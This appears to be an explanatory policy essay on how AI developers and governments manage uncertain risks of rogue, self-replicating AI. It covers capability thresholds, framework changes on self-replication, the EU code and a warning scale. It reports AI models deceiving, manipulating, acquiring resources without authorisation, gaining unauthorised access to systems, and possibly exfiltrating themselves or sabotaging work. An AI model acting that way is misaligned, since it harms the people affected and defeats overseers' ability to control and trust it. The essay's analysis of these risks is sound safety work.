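AI companies have had to make decisions without agreement on any of this. Their main tool is the capability threshold. A company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has it. This lets the company base its decisions on what tests can at least partly show, without having to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can do.

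When tests are inconclusive, a company can act as though the model has crossed the threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework. In response, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Fortune reported that about a month later, OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated critical.

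Acting on risks that cannot be ruled out is cautious, but this approach becomes less useful if companies can no longer rule anything out. In February, Anthropic (2026) said it did not think Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore wrote a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work.

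### What happened to the self-replication thresholds

The ability to self-replicate was prominent in the first company frameworks, but three leading companies later gave it a smaller role.

| Company | First framework | First major change | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: early signs of autonomous replication trigger stricter safeguards | 2024: becomes a "checkpoint" for further testing | Rewritten policy centres on regular reports about overall risk |
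| OpenAI | 2023: part of a tracked category called model autonomy | 2025: moves to a list of research topics | Acquiring resources despite countermeasures is an example in the top loss-of-control tier |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: part of a category called autonomy | 2025: category disappears and deceptive alignment comes in | No threshold for self-replication, but one for stealth and awareness of its situation |

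A reader commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* was unsettled that Anthropic had downgraded the replication test without explaining why. The forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* noted a related shift from "containment" to "security". Security mainly means preventing thieves from taking the model's weights, while containment also includes preventing the model from smuggling them out itself.

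In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication and adaptation to a list of research topics, for abilities that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Axios described this as adding a new category for models that could self-replicate. The category was new as a research topic, but the earlier framework had already covered the ability under model autonomy, with more formal consequences.

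Google DeepMind's first framework, dated May 2024 in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), had an autonomy threshold for a model that could obtain resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The 2025 version dropped this threshold. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company begins regular assessments once a model is stealthy and aware enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control. The framework also mentions that security measures protect against a model "exfiltrating itself".

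There is a reasonable case for these changes. METR also gave rogue replication a lower priority than automated AI research, and a model able to evade its developer's monitoring may be dangerous wherever it runs. Self-replication is also mostly a combination of other skills, such as hacking, that companies test anyway. But a model could become good at copying itself before it crosses any of the remaining thresholds. Replication ability has already risen steeply in AISI's tests, and none of the three companies has a dedicated threshold for it. Some laboratories still test replication separately. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats it as one of five main risks.

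The companies also judge their own results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the newest version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. And no company's framework binds the developers of other models, including open-weight models, which can spread without escaping.

### The European code and the warning levels

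The European Union's code of practice gives companies less choice about which risks to consider. A template that METR (2025) prepared for companies lists the code's four main categories as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A company that signs the code has to assess all four, even if it thinks one is far-fetched.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company puts this into practice. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it divides loss of control into three tiers of ability. In the top tier, a model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects, and people can't reliably tell whether it is evading their control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and expects them to change. The code lists self-replication as a possible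 source of loss of control, but OpenAI's corresponding passage omits it.

The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Analysts decide in advance which signs would be worrying, then record when they appear. The Institute chose seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its scale runs from Level 0, with no signs, to Level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work.

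Like a threshold, this scale doesn't require a probability, and it can draw on events at many companies. But its levels are open to interpretation. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology rated the summer's incidents at Level 2, which covers isolated or sporadic cases. It also found three of the scale's signs in the UK test of Claude Mythos 5: resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The description of Level 4 includes three or more signs in a single case, along with widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The UK case belongs at Level 4 if one of those features is enough, but Level 2 is reasonable if a case needs all of them.

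### Measures that make sense either way

If a measure's ordinary benefits exceed its cost, it is worth taking however likely a rogue AI is. Suppose a country spends $200 million a year replacing insecure routers and cameras, which prevents a tenth of the $3 billion it would otherwise lose each year to botnets and related fraud. The programme saves $300 million a year, so it is worthwhile even if no AI ever spreads by itself. If one does, there will be fewer insecure devices that could sustain the outbreak.

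Better protection for schools, hospitals and water systems passes the same test. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen that autumn. Such protection would not help much against a rogue AI that stays inside its developer's data centre, so the developer also has to watch its own agents. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the same conditions enabled all the summer's incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Avoiding lawsuits is reason enough for a company to fix these.

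Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, however AI develops. Incident reporting also builds the record of past events that forecasters lack. A useful report would include how often nothing went wrong, so that readers could tell whether a problem was common or rare. For example, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs, it found unauthorised access to real systems in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500.

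Existing rules may miss many such events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that a narrow reading of the Act could let incidents like the Hugging Face attack go unreported. It cites the RubyGems uploads of May 2026 and a June breach of an Australian government health portal as further examples. Fortune reported that OpenAI had also failed to disclose its agents' use of the German wiki.

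Governments have been slow to adopt even these measures. Kapoor and Narayanan say this is because resilience requires money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and businesses, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order.

### Measures that depend on a high risk

Slowing AI development is different because it would do a lot of harm if the danger is small. Suppose faster progress would eventually save 500,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a slowdown would postpone that by six months. The delay would result in 250,000 more deaths. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower the total chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people by at least 0.025 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, the slowdown has to remove only 1/400 of the risk. For someone who puts it at 0.02%, the slowdown would not be worthwhile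 even if it eliminated the risk.

How much risk a delay removes depends on what people do with the time. Kapoor and Narayanan think nonproliferation can keep dangerous abilities out of general reach for a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind the leading models. They still see some value in testing models before release if this gives defenders time to prepare. For someone who expects very capable AI soon, a few months of repairs to the most exposed systems could matter a great deal.

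The two views conflict most directly over open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor think releasing them spreads power and helps defenders, while people who fear uncontrolled spread think that once a sufficiently capable model is released, no one can ever shut it down. A compromise, such as releasing only the second-best models, might satisfy neither side, because it would withhold the best tools from defenders and still give a spreading AI a capable model to use.

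Governments can prepare to restrict AI without doing so yet. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, calls this "optionality". It argues that if AI may transform society within ten years, and nobody knows what dangers it will bring, governments should build the ability to respond to a broad range of scenarios. They could, for example, hire technical staff and decide in advance who has the authority to halt a training run. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want policymakers to be better prepared to change course if AI develops in unexpected ways. These preparations cost much less than a slowdown, but a government that has built the power to stop AI development may be tempted to use it too soon.
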